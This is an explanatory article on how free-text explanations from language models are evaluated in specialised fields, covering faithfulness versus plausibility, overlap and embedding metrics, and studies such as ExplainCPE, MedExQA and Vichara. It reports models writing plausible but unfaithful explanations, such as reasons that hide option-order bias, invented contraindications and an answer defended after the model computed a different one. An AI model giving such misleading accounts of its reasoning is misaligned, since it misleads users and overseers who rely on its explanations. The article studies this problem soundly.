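# Evaluating free-text explanations of language model decisions in specialised domains

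## What a free-text explanation is

A free-text explanation gives the reasons for a decision in ordinary sentences. When a language model makes the decision, the same model usually writes the explanation too. For example, a user asks which drug suits a patient, and the model names a drug and writes a paragraph explaining the choice. In medicine, law or fact-checking, where mistakes can have serious consequences, that paragraph gives the user something to examine besides the answer. People disagree about whether it also gives the user any insight into the model, partly because they mean different things by a good explanation.

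### Free text and its neighbours

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets of human explanations, defines free-text explanations as written justifications that need not keep to the words of the input. In one of its examples, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", and the second is "A white race dog runs around his yard". The right label is contradiction, and the free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither sentence contains that fact. Free text can bring in knowledge from outside the input, which makes it attractive for tasks that depend on such knowledge.

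Extracted evidence consists only of passages copied from the input. In the dog example, it might be the words "track" and "yard", and the reader would have to work out why they clash. Many papers call this kind of explanation a highlight or an extractive rationale.

Structured explanations use ordinary language but follow rules about form. In the WorldTree datasets of school science questions, for instance, an explanation consists of about six single-sentence facts linked by shared words.

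Feature scores use numbers instead of sentences. Each word of the input gets a score that estimates how much it influenced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute these scores. The simplest is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes.

Extracted evidence and feature scores both point to parts of the input, so an experimenter can test them by removing those parts and running the model again. A free-text explanation may rest on a fact that appears nowhere in the input, and then, as Sun notes, there is nothing to remove. Free text about a model can also come from a separate decoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines decoders of this kind, which turn a model's internal activity into English. The explanations discussed here are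 reasons that the model itself gives for an answer.

The field grew out of English datasets about everyday knowledge. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to explain some 570,000 sentence pairs of the kind just described. In a typical example, one sentence describes an adult holding a stick, the other says the adult is empty-handed, and the worker's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected CoS-E, a set of short reasons for the right answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, found that 88% of the 1,221 explanations in one part of CoS-E added no background knowledge. One worker had explained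 why a person would like a large house with the sentence "This word is most relevant". Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, released ECQA, which covers about 11,000 of the same questions and also includes arguments against the wrong options. Asked where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the CoS-E worker wrote "A frisbee floats on air", while the ECQA annotator described the disc, placed it in the air during play, and added that a roof or a tree becomes possible only afterwards. In all three projects the annotators saw the correct answer before they wrote, so their explanations justify that answer and contain no information about how any model reached it.

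### Reasons before the answer and after it

A model can write its reasons before its answer, as a chain of thought, or after it, as a post-hoc explanation. Rajani and colleagues made the same distinction in 2019, calling the first kind "reasoning" and the second "rationalization".

The order can be put in symbols, adapted slightly from Sun. Let $x$ be the input, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer and $z$ the explanation, and read $\sim p(\cdot \mid \cdot)$ as "drawn with probabilities that depend on whatever stands to the right of the bar". A post-hoc explanation arises like this:

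$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

A chain of thought arises like this:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$$

In the post-hoc case, the expression for the answer does not include $z$, so the explanation cannot have influenced it. The explanation may still correctly describe what influenced the answer, just as a person can give an honest account of a choice after making it, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

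A chain of thought often influences the answer. Researchers first adopted the technique because it raised accuracy on arithmetic and other problems with several steps. However, the answer depends on the question $x$ as well as the steps $z$, so a model could in principle choose its answer from the question alone and ignore the steps. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A model writes that someone starts with 10 apples, eats 3 and collects 5 more, and so has 12. The steps are correct, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the model did the sum or matched the problem to a familiar pattern from its training data.

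Camburu and colleagues tried a stricter arrangement. One network wrote an explanation, and a second network chose the label from that explanation alone, without seeing the original sentences. This system's accuracy was 81.7%, against 84.0% for a network that chose the label first. The share of correct explanations, which the researchers scored by hand on the first 100 test examples, rose from about 35% to 64%. But the explanation-first system also had an attention mechanism, a component that lets a network weigh different words of its input as it writes, and without it the share was about 50%. The researchers had also selected the label-first network purely for the accuracy of its labels. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a system can base its decision on a written explanation with only a small loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence about the effect of order alone.

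### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most later work takes two terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

"Convincing" could mean that an explanation convinces a reader that the answer is right, or that the model really worked in the way described. Jacovi and Goldberg's later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls an explanation plausible if it persuades people that the model's prediction is right, even if the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

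Researchers can check faithfulness directly for a very simple model. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so a faithful explanation must give each input an influence that agrees with its product, as *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out. Nobody can yet work out the reasons for a large language model's answer from its billions of weights in this way, so researchers must rely on indirect tests.

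An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, show a model that had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. With the options in the order (A) implausible, (B) plausible, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player like Silva could certainly take one. With the options swapped, it chose B again, which now meant implausible, and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws and midfielders like Silva do not. To someone who knows little about football, either explanation sounds reasonable. Neither mentions the position of the options, the only thing that had changed. (A model's output can also vary from one run to the next, so a single pair of answers does not prove that position was the cause. But if it was, both explanations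 left out the reason that mattered.)

An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Camburu and colleagues recall a classifier that sorted documents into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Suppose it had given the explanation "this text is about atheism because its header contains the word 'Posting'". That would persuade nobody that the text was about atheism, but it would be a fair account of what the classifier did and very useful to anyone deciding whether to trust it.

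Faithfulness is also different from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning against confusing faithfulness with giving the right argument for the task. When a model decides for a bad reason, an explanation that reports that reason is faithful, while one that gives the textbook argument instead is unfaithful, even if every sentence in it is true.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought it was dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome. They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation loses something by simplifying, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They thought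 the practical question was whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

Language models make the danger more pressing because they readily produce plausible explanations. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to training on a vast range of human writing, followed by tuning on human feedback, which encourages responses that resemble human reasoning. Neither step checks an explanation against the computation that produced the answer.

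### The case of the antiemetic

A question from *ExplainCPE* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of questions and explanations for the Chinese pharmacist examination, illustrates all these distinctions. In the paper's English translation, a 65-year-old woman has received her second cycle of chemotherapy for breast cancer, and the examinee must identify which antiemetic (a drug against nausea and vomiting) she must not have. The options are metoclopramide, ondansetron, dexamethasone, diphenhydramine and aprepitant.

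The correct option is metoclopramide. The reference explanation, the human-approved text that serves as the standard, groups the five drugs by how they act and then states, without giving a reason, that patients with breast cancer must not take metoclopramide as an antiemetic.

GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, chose metoclopramide, which was the right answer. Its explanation correctly described the drug as a dopamine receptor antagonist, but gave the patient's age as the reason to avoid it, because it may cause drowsiness, poor coordination and restlessness in elderly patients. It also described the other four drugs as safe in older patients. It did not use the cancer as a reason. Li and colleagues mark this as an error and remark that a wrong explanation is hard to detect when the answer is right.

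ChatGPT, the weaker of the two models, chose ondansetron. It wrote that the drug is contraindicated in pregnancy and in patients with poor liver function, and concluded that it was contraindicated "in this case". The question mentions neither condition. The explanation is fluent and uses the right vocabulary, so a reader in a hurry might well accept it.

Both models gave the answer first and an "Analysis" second, so both explanations are post-hoc, although each ends with a "so" or "therefore" as if the analysis had led to the answer. Such wording can be misleading, as another question in the collection shows. Asked to calculate a drug's volume of distribution, ChatGPT first answered 50 litres. In its analysis it then correctly calculated 20 litres, which was one of the options, but still justified 50 litres on the grounds that such volumes are common.

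One could judge GPT-4's explanation of the metoclopramide answer by whether it matches the reference. It reaches the same answer and shares much of the pharmacology, but it differs on the single point that decides the case.

One could ask a pharmacist whether the explanation is acceptable and whether it relies on the considerations a pharmacist would use. Someone who knows the rule about breast cancer would probably reject it, but someone who checks only that the option is right and the prose sensible might accept it.

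The reference cannot show whether GPT-4 actually based its answer on the patient's age, because it describes the medicine and not the model. GPT-4 may have relied on her age, in which case the explanation is faithful but medically wrong. Or it may have used a link between metoclopramide and breast cancer learned in training, then written a different reason. Changing her age to 40 while keeping the cancer would help distinguish these possibilities.

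A final test is whether the explanation helps a reader predict GPT-4's next answers. A reader who took it at face value would expect the model to rule out metoclopramide for a 70-year-old man with lung cancer but accept it for a 40-year-old woman with breast cancer. If the model did the opposite, the explanation would have left the reader worse informed than no explanation.

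## Comparing an explanation with a reference written by a human

Comparing the wording of a free-text explanation with a reference explanation is a quick way to judge it, and needs no expert once the references exist. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, timed several methods on 500 medical questions. Scores based on text similarity took 9 minutes on average, while human raters needed about 62 hours. This speed is useful only if explanations that match the reference more closely are better, and in specialised fields they often aren't.

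### Counting shared words

Chin-Yew Lin devised ROUGE in 2004 to judge automatic summaries, and researchers later applied it to explanations. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Let $m$ be the number of matches, $c$ the number of words (or pairs) in the model's explanation and $r$ the number in the reference. Precision is the matched share of the model's explanation, and recall is the matched share of the reference. The usual score, F1, combines them:

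$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

A one-line reference for the antiemetic question might be "metoclopramide is prohibited because she has breast cancer". A model that wrongly gives the patient's age as the reason might write "metoclopramide is prohibited because she is over 65". Both sentences have eight words, and they share five ("metoclopramide", "is", "prohibited", "because" and "she"). The model's second "is" does not count because the reference contains the word only once. Precision and recall are both 5/8, so the ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.625.

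A correct paraphrase, "patients with breast tumours must not receive this drug", has nine words and shares only "breast" with the reference, so its F1 is 2/17, or about 0.12. The medically wrong explanation scores about five times as high, so anyone who relied on ROUGE-1 would prefer it.

The other versions of ROUGE do no better on this case. The table includes two more variants, one that adds a pharmacological reason and one that reverses the meaning.

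| Explanation | Medically right? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metoclopramide is prohibited because she is over 65 | no | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| patients with breast tumours must not receive this drug | yes | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| metoclopramide is prohibited because she has breast cancer and the drug raises prolactin | yes | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| metoclopramide is not prohibited because she has breast cancer | no | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

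The usual reason for the rule is that prolactin, a hormone, may stimulate some breast tumours. An explanation that mentions prolactin is more informative than the reference, but loses marks for every word that is not in the reference. The sentence with "not" means the opposite of the truth, yet it gets the highest score of the four.

These sentences are short to make the problem obvious. It is harder to spot in a longer explanation, because most of the text is background that good and bad explanations share. Most of the official reference for this question lists classes of antiemetic, and a model can match much of that list whatever reason it gives for ruling out metoclopramide.

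The score also depends on what counts as a word. Chinese is written without spaces, so a program has to compare single characters or first divide the text into words. The Chinese words for "breast cancer" (乳腺癌) and "breast tumour" (乳腺肿瘤) share two characters. A program that compares characters would find a partial match, while one that compares whole words might find none. ROUGE scores from Chinese and English datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

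BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also counts shared word sequences but focuses on precision. METEOR can also match synonyms using a dictionary.

### Comparing words by meaning

BERTScore, introduced in 2019, was meant to deal with paraphrase. It uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence. Words with related meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how similar they are. Write $r_i$ for the embeddings of the reference's words and $c_j$ for those of the model's explanation. Each word is then paired with its closest counterpart in the other text:

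$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(r_i, c_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(r_i, c_j)$$

Here $|r|$ and $|c|$ are the lengths of the two texts, and F1 combines $P$ and $R$ as before. The similarity of "tumours" to "cancer" and of "drug" to "metoclopramide" can now count, so the correct paraphrase should score much higher.

However, the wrong explanation also still gets credit, because BERTScore averages over all the words. In its basic form each word counts equally, so the word that decides the case has no more weight than "she" or "because". "Over 65" is a poor match for "breast cancer", but five other words match almost perfectly. BLEURT, a related score, makes the comparison with a language model that has had further training.

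McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that overlap scores may penalise a correct answer for its phrasing. Embedding scores handle paraphrase better, but can remain insensitive to negations, numbers and named entities. In pharmacy those are often the details that matter, since a dose is a number, a contraindication is a negation and a drug is a named entity. They add that both kinds of score, designed for shorter, more constrained texts, are often inadequate for the long outputs of today's models.

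### How ExplainCPE was built and scored

ExplainCPE, the source of the antiemetic question, is a useful test because it reports both ROUGE scores and human ratings. Li and colleagues gathered more than 7,000 multiple-choice questions for China's pharmacist licensing examination, each with five options, an answer and an explanation. The 189 test questions come from the official 2020 and 2021 papers, and their reference explanations come from the official solutions. The remaining questions came from sources such as websites and exercise books. After removing duplicates and incomplete questions, the researchers split these at random into 6,867 for training and 500 for development.

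Three doctoral students from Peking Union Medical College, who had all completed residency training, checked 320 of the collected items for accuracy and completeness. They accepted 318 of the answers and 317 of the explanations, about 99% of each. That is reassuring for material gathered partly from the internet. But the students only judged whether each explanation was good, and ROUGE measures overlap with that one explanation, so an equally good explanation that is worded differently can score low.

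The researchers asked each model for an answer and an explanation. They varied the prompt, giving zero, one, four or eight worked examples, with or without an instruction, and reported each model's best result. For three of the six models they gave ROUGE scores beside the accuracy:

| Measure | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | ChatGLM-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 54.5% | 29.1% |
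| ROUGE-1 | 0.384 | 0.341 | 0.315 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.140 | 0.114 | 0.099 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.247 | 0.216 | 0.184 |

The other three models have only accuracy scores: 40.2% for GPT-3, 33.3% for BELLE-7B-2M and 27.0% for ChatYuan. Random guessing would give 20%, and only GPT-4 passed. Some models did not reliably produce an answer with an explanation, even when asked.

ROUGE ranks the three models it covers in the same order as accuracy does, but this would happen by chance one time in six, and the order depends on the prompt. With no worked examples, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had almost the same ROUGE-1 scores (0.343 and 0.336), although GPT-4 answered 70.4% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 49.7%.

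With an instruction and eight examples, ChatGPT scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on all three versions of ROUGE. Its ROUGE-1 was 0.373 to GPT-4's 0.368, but its accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4. The examples raised ChatGPT's ROUGE-1 by 0.037 and its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT picked up the style of the references from the examples. The references tend to open with a phrase like "This question examines" and end by stating which option to choose. Copying this style will increase the word overlap with the references without any gain in pharmacy knowledge.

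### What the human raters found

Li and colleagues also saw limits in ROUGE, and asked human annotators to rate the explanations of three models from 1 to 5 on five questions:

- Is the explanation a well-formed sentence?
- Does it support the label, meaning the answer given?
- Is its content factually correct?
- Does it provide a valid line of reasoning for the label?
- Does it add new information, or only recombine what was in the input?

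They then had GPT-4 rate explanations on the same five points.

| Rater | Model rated | Well-formed | Support | Correctness | Validity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | GPT-4 | 4.99 | 4.96 | 4.03 | 4.60 | 4.57 |
| Humans | ChatGPT | 4.99 | 4.96 | 3.16 | 4.24 | 4.39 |
| Humans | ChatGLM-6B | 4.48 | 3.93 | 2.05 | 3.16 | 3.37 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 3.72 | 4.54 | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.10 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 3.42 | 4.00 | 3.84 | 3.94 | 3.84 |
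| GPT-4 | ChatGLM-6B | 2.90 | 3.32 | 3.06 | 3.24 | 3.34 |

Human raters gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT the same score, 4.96 out of 5, for how well their explanations supported the answers they gave. ChatGPT got nearly half of its answers wrong, so many of its explanations must have supported wrong answers well. The models differed in factual correctness, where GPT-4 scored 4.03 and ChatGPT 3.16.

This is a serious problem for users who cannot check the pharmacology. They can see whether an explanation is well written and whether it leads to the stated answer, but the human raters could not tell the better model from the worse one on those two points.

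The raters were also fairly generous about reasoning. They gave ChatGPT 4.24 for validity, more than a point above its score for factual correctness. A conclusion can follow logically from false premises, so it makes sense to rate validity and correctness separately; a single overall score would have hidden the difference. None of the five questions covers whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer, so even perfect ratings would not show whether the explanation is faithful.

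As a rater, GPT-4 ranked the three models in the same order as the humans did, but it scored all of them higher on correctness. The difference was larger for models the humans had scored lower, at 0.39 points for GPT-4's own explanations, 0.68 for ChatGPT's and 1.01 for ChatGLM-6B's. As a result, GPT-4 put its own explanations 0.58 points above ChatGPT's and 1.36 above ChatGLM-6B's, while the humans put them 0.87 and 1.98 points above.

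The model judge was stricter than the humans on form, and found differences between GPT-4 and ChatGPT where the humans found none. Its agreement with the humans on the order of the systems gives some support for using a model judge to rank systems, but not for trusting its score as a measure of how many errors an explanation contains.

People can also make mistakes when comparing an explanation with a reference. In one example from Li and colleagues, ChatGPT had to identify the false statement about isotretinoin, an acne drug. The false statement was that dry skin calls for lowering the dose or stopping treatment; the reference instead recommends products that repair the skin barrier. ChatGPT chose a different option, and its explanation repeated the false statement as advice. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the explanation as correct and in line with the reference, and count only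 the chosen option as wrong. Most of the explanation agrees with the reference, which may be why they missed the false advice.

### Later results on the same examination

The accuracies reported in ExplainCPE are now largely out of date. *Assessing LLMs' Performance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer models in February and March 2025 on 2,306 questions from the 2017 to 2021 examinations. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90.0% correctly and ChatGPT-4o 76.1%.

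In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five models in April 2026 on 480 questions from the 2024 examination. Kimi 2.6 scored 89.6%, Doubao 2.0 89.0%, DeepSeek V3.2 87.3%, Qwen 3.5 77.9% and ChatGPT 5.4 72.5%. All five were above the 60% pass mark.

GPT-4's 75.7% and ChatGPT 5.4's 72.5% came from different questions, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. Huang and colleagues included some questions with several correct options and gave no credit for an incomplete selection. They ran each question once, through public web interfaces, and told the models to output only the letter of the answer. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in data, prompts and criteria across 14 studies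 of Chinese medical examinations, only one of which covered the pharmacist examination.

Neither of the newer pharmacist studies can be used to update the ExplainCPE ratings. Huang and colleagues instructed the models not to give explanations. Wang and colleagues examined explanations for just two questions, which they had picked because DeepSeek-R1 got them right and ChatGPT-4o got them wrong. In one, the models had to rank three cough medicines by strength, and ChatGPT-4o gave a fluent explanation that mixed up the drugs' properties. That is the same weakness as in 2023, but two hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate how common it is. Newer models choose the right option more often, so their explanations have probably become more accurate too, but someone would have to rate them to find out by how much.

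### Using more than one reference

One way to avoid relying on a single wording is to write several references. *MedExQA* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for 965 English questions from five fields that other medical datasets neglect: biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy, and speech and language pathology. Each question has two reference explanations of about 83 words on average. Human checkers made sure that the two differed in style and that both gave an understandable reason for the answer.

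In the metoclopramide example, suppose the second reference is "patients with breast cancer must not take this drug". The correct paraphrase shares seven of its nine words with this reference, so its ROUGE-1 rises from 0.12 to 0.78 if the program keeps the better of the two matches. The explanation that gives her age as the reason still scores 0.625 against the original reference. Under this rule, extra references can raise a good explanation's low score, but they never lower a bad explanation's score.

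Kim and colleagues scored explanations from 22 models with BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore, giving zero to any that came with a wrong answer. Three annotators with master's degrees in health subjects also marked the models' responses to 25 questions, five per field. A response earned 1 if both answer and explanation were correct, 0.5 if the answer was correct but the explanation was wrong or unfinished, and 0 if the answer was wrong or the explanation was missing or irrelevant.

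The correlation between the automatic scores and the human marks was 0.9347 with one reference and 0.9385 with two. (A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the increase is small, but still take it as a sign that scores based on several references agree better with human judgement. With 22 models and 25 marked questions, a change of 0.004 is too small to support that conclusion.

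The high correlation compares models rather than individual explanations, since correlating the 22 models' average automatic scores with their average human marks gives exactly 0.9385. The models range from a Llama 2 version that earned no marks to a GPT-4 version that averaged 4.6 out of 5, so almost any sensible score would separate them. Both the program and the annotators also give zero for a wrong answer, so some of the agreement comes from the answers rather than the explanations.

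Scoring wrong answers as zero also makes the explanation score depend on the answer key. In speech and language pathology, GPT-4 got only about 31% of the test questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yet it earned full marks on the five questions the annotators marked in that field. Kim and colleagues suggest that models have seen little text on this speciality. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and would give good explanations a score of zero. Five questions are too few to show which is the cause.

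### How well the scores follow expert judgement

Automatic scores seem to agree much less with human ratings in studies that examine explanations more closely. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,524 difficult clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA* and 308 questions from the study website Medbullets, all with expert explanations. They told the models the correct answer and asked them to explain it, so that an explanation would not score badly just because the model had picked the wrong option. Human ratings correlated only weakly with the automatic scores, which included ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT.

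Zhou and colleagues had medical experts write step-by-step reasoning for their 500 questions and score the reasoning of twelve models. The correlations between the experts' scores and five text-similarity metrics, including BERTScore and ROUGE-L, ranged from −0.17 to 0.45. A negative correlation means that explanations closer to the experts' own reasoning tended to receive lower scores. BERTScore gave its highest average, 0.630, to Med42-70B, which the experts ranked last. An embedding metric can therefore be wrong even on the simpler task of ranking whole models.

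*EXCGEC*, however, found the overlap scores METEOR and ROUGE effective in its human evaluation. It is a benchmark of 8,216 examples for correcting Chinese grammar, with free-text explanations of individual corrections. Overlap scores probably suit this task better because an explanation of one grammatical correction has to name a particular error and change, so good explanations are likely to share many words. A clinical explanation can reach the right conclusion by several routes, and one wrong detail can spoil it. The case for overlap scores is therefore strongest where there are few good ways to phrase an explanation, and anyone using them in a new field should first check them against human ratings from that field.

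References can also be useful without counting shared words. Zhou and colleagues gave a model judge the expert's reasoning as a list of points to look for. In one case, a man develops pneumonia a week after entering hospital with a stroke. The expert reasons that the blood results and fever suggest a bacterial infection, that the timing suggests he caught it in hospital, and that the most common cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*. The model being evaluated made the first two points in its own words but named a different bacterium, so it scored two out of three.

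Scores from a judge that had the expert's reasoning correlated with the experts' own scores at 0.68 to 0.87. When the same kind of judge did not have that reasoning, the correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, and all twelve models scored high, from 0.82 to 0.91.

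## Ratings by experts and by language models

Researchers usually check an automatic score against ratings by people, so the check is only as reliable as those ratings. Unlike a word count, a specialist can spot a false contraindication in a fluent paragraph. But specialists are expensive and disagree with one another, and each rating covers only the question on the rating sheet.

### How a rating study works

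*WT5?!* (2020), an early study of models that explain their own answers, asked crowd workers only whether each explanation supported the predicted label. People can judge this without specialist knowledge, because an explanation can support a label without being true. Five workers independently rated each of 100 examples per dataset, and every batch of ten included a question with a known answer to catch inattentive workers.

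Studies with several criteria often describe what each mark means. Sun, for example, uses a seven-point scale on which an explanation gets low marks for coverage if it misses the most critical points, middling marks if it gives a reason but not the main one, and high marks if it gives the most important reasons. GPT-4's explanation of the antiemetic question cited the patient's age, so it would earn a middling mark at best.

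Such descriptions help raters use the scale consistently, but they can favour some kinds of explanation over others. Sun's lowest band for non-redundancy includes explanations with "elements that do not appear in the input text". That makes sense if the task is to check a claim against supplied evidence, but it would count against "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", which explains the decision by adding an outside fact.

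In a blinded study, raters don't know which system wrote which explanation. The organisers remove the names, shuffle the order and preferably mix in some explanations by people. Otherwise a rater who expects one model to be better may mark its explanations more generously. The organisers also have to decide whether raters see the correct answer. Raters who see it can catch errors more easily, but they may mark down sound reasoning because it led to the wrong option.

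Several people should rate the same explanations, so that the organisers can measure agreement. The raw percentage of matching ratings can mislead. Suppose two pharmacists each approve 90% of explanations. Even if they decided at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the pharmacists agree on 90% of the explanations, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance agreement but allows more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing ratings and ordered scales. All three equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

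### Three advocates on Indian appeals

In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) had lawyers rate explanations of appeal judgments. Their system reads the English-language documents of an appeal to the Supreme Court of India or a high court. It predicts whether the court granted the appeal, then writes an explanation under fixed headings such as facts, legal issues, applicable law and reasoning. They ran the system with four language models.

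Three practising advocates, each with seven or eight years' experience, rated 25 explanations per model from 1 to 5 on clarity, linking and usefulness. Clarity covered structure, readability and coherence. Linking covered how well the explanation connected the facts to the predicted outcome. Usefulness covered the explanation's practical value to a legal professional.

The table shows their average ratings alongside ROUGE-1 scores, which are calculated against an expert's reference explanation. The two datasets are PredEx, with 3,044 appeals, and ILDC_expert, with 56. The last column shows how often the system predicted the outcome correctly on PredEx.

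| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | ROUGE-1, PredEx | ROUGE-1, ILDC_expert | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 81.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 32.1 | 31.2 | 76.9% |

The advocates clearly preferred GPT-4o mini and put Qwen2.5-7B last or nearly last on every criterion, but Qwen2.5-7B had the highest ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, BLEU and METEOR scores on both datasets. Its ROUGE-1 lead on PredEx was only 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs, but its BLEU score there was more than twice GPT-4o mini's (7.06 against 3.24). BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, was highest for Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, the advocates' top two. The advocates therefore disagreed mainly with the scores that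 count shared words, which Nair and Anish had expected to be unreliable here because their structured explanations look quite different from the references.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.66 for clarity, 0.70 for linking and 0.63 for usefulness, which is good for judgements of this kind. However, 25 explanations per model is a small sample, and Nair and Anish do not report whether the advocates knew which model had written what. (They also report a standard deviation of 0.21 across the three advocates for the linking score of 4.96. That can't be right if it refers to the advocates' averages. None of these can exceed 5, so they must lie much closer together.)

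Some criteria also measure less than their names suggest. The linking criterion concerns the predicted outcome, so a persuasive argument for a wrong prediction can score 5. Mistral-7B made the fewest correct predictions but got the second-best ratings.

The main text defines usefulness as helping a lawyer understand the court's reasoning, but the instructions to the advocates define it in terms of understanding "the reasoning behind the AI's decision". The advocates saw the case document, the prediction and the explanation, none of which showed how the model had reached its prediction. They could judge whether the explanation was a good account of the case, so a high mark for usefulness is evidence that it was, but is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

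### An early warning about ratings

Even a rating of usefulness may not predict whether an explanation is useful for a particular purpose. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings of explanations with whether the explanations helped another model answer correctly.

One study trained two versions of GPT-2, a small language model: one to write explanations only, and the other to write explanations and choose labels. A separate classifier then used the question, a possible answer and the generated explanation to predict whether the answer was right. This test used the commonsense questions in ECQA, and the study ran a similar one on the sentence pairs in e-SNLI.

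Three of the researchers rated explanations for 200 examples from each dataset. They answered yes or no to the same five questions that Li and colleagues later used for ExplainCPE, including whether the explanation was factually correct and whether it gave a valid line of reasoning. The results for ECQA were:

| Measure | Model that only explains | Model that explains and answers | Human-written explanations |
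|---|---|---|---|
| Rated factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% | 59.3% |
| Rated as valid reasoning | 28.5% | 10.7% | 49.0% |
| Classifier's accuracy with the explanation | 46.0% | 46.8% | 94.5% |

The raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in the first model's explanations, yet the classifier did no better with them. Both sets did help, since the classifier's accuracy without any explanation was 33.8%. (These figures come from classifiers trained on the same kind of explanation that they later received. Classifiers trained only on human explanations did badly with generated ones, at 25.3% and 23.1%.)

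On e-SNLI, the raters accepted about two thirds of the generated explanations as valid, but adding them reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89.8% to about 86.5%.

Kunz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that false statements can still contain helpful hints. One question asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artifacts, and the possible answer was "painful memories". The first model wrote, reasonably, that painful memories are not a feeling. The second wrote that "a person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person". That is nonsense, but the word "embarrassed" might point the classifier towards a better answer. Label leakage is another possibility. Some ECQA explanations just state that an option is not correct, and a classifier can learn to use such wording without following any reasoning.

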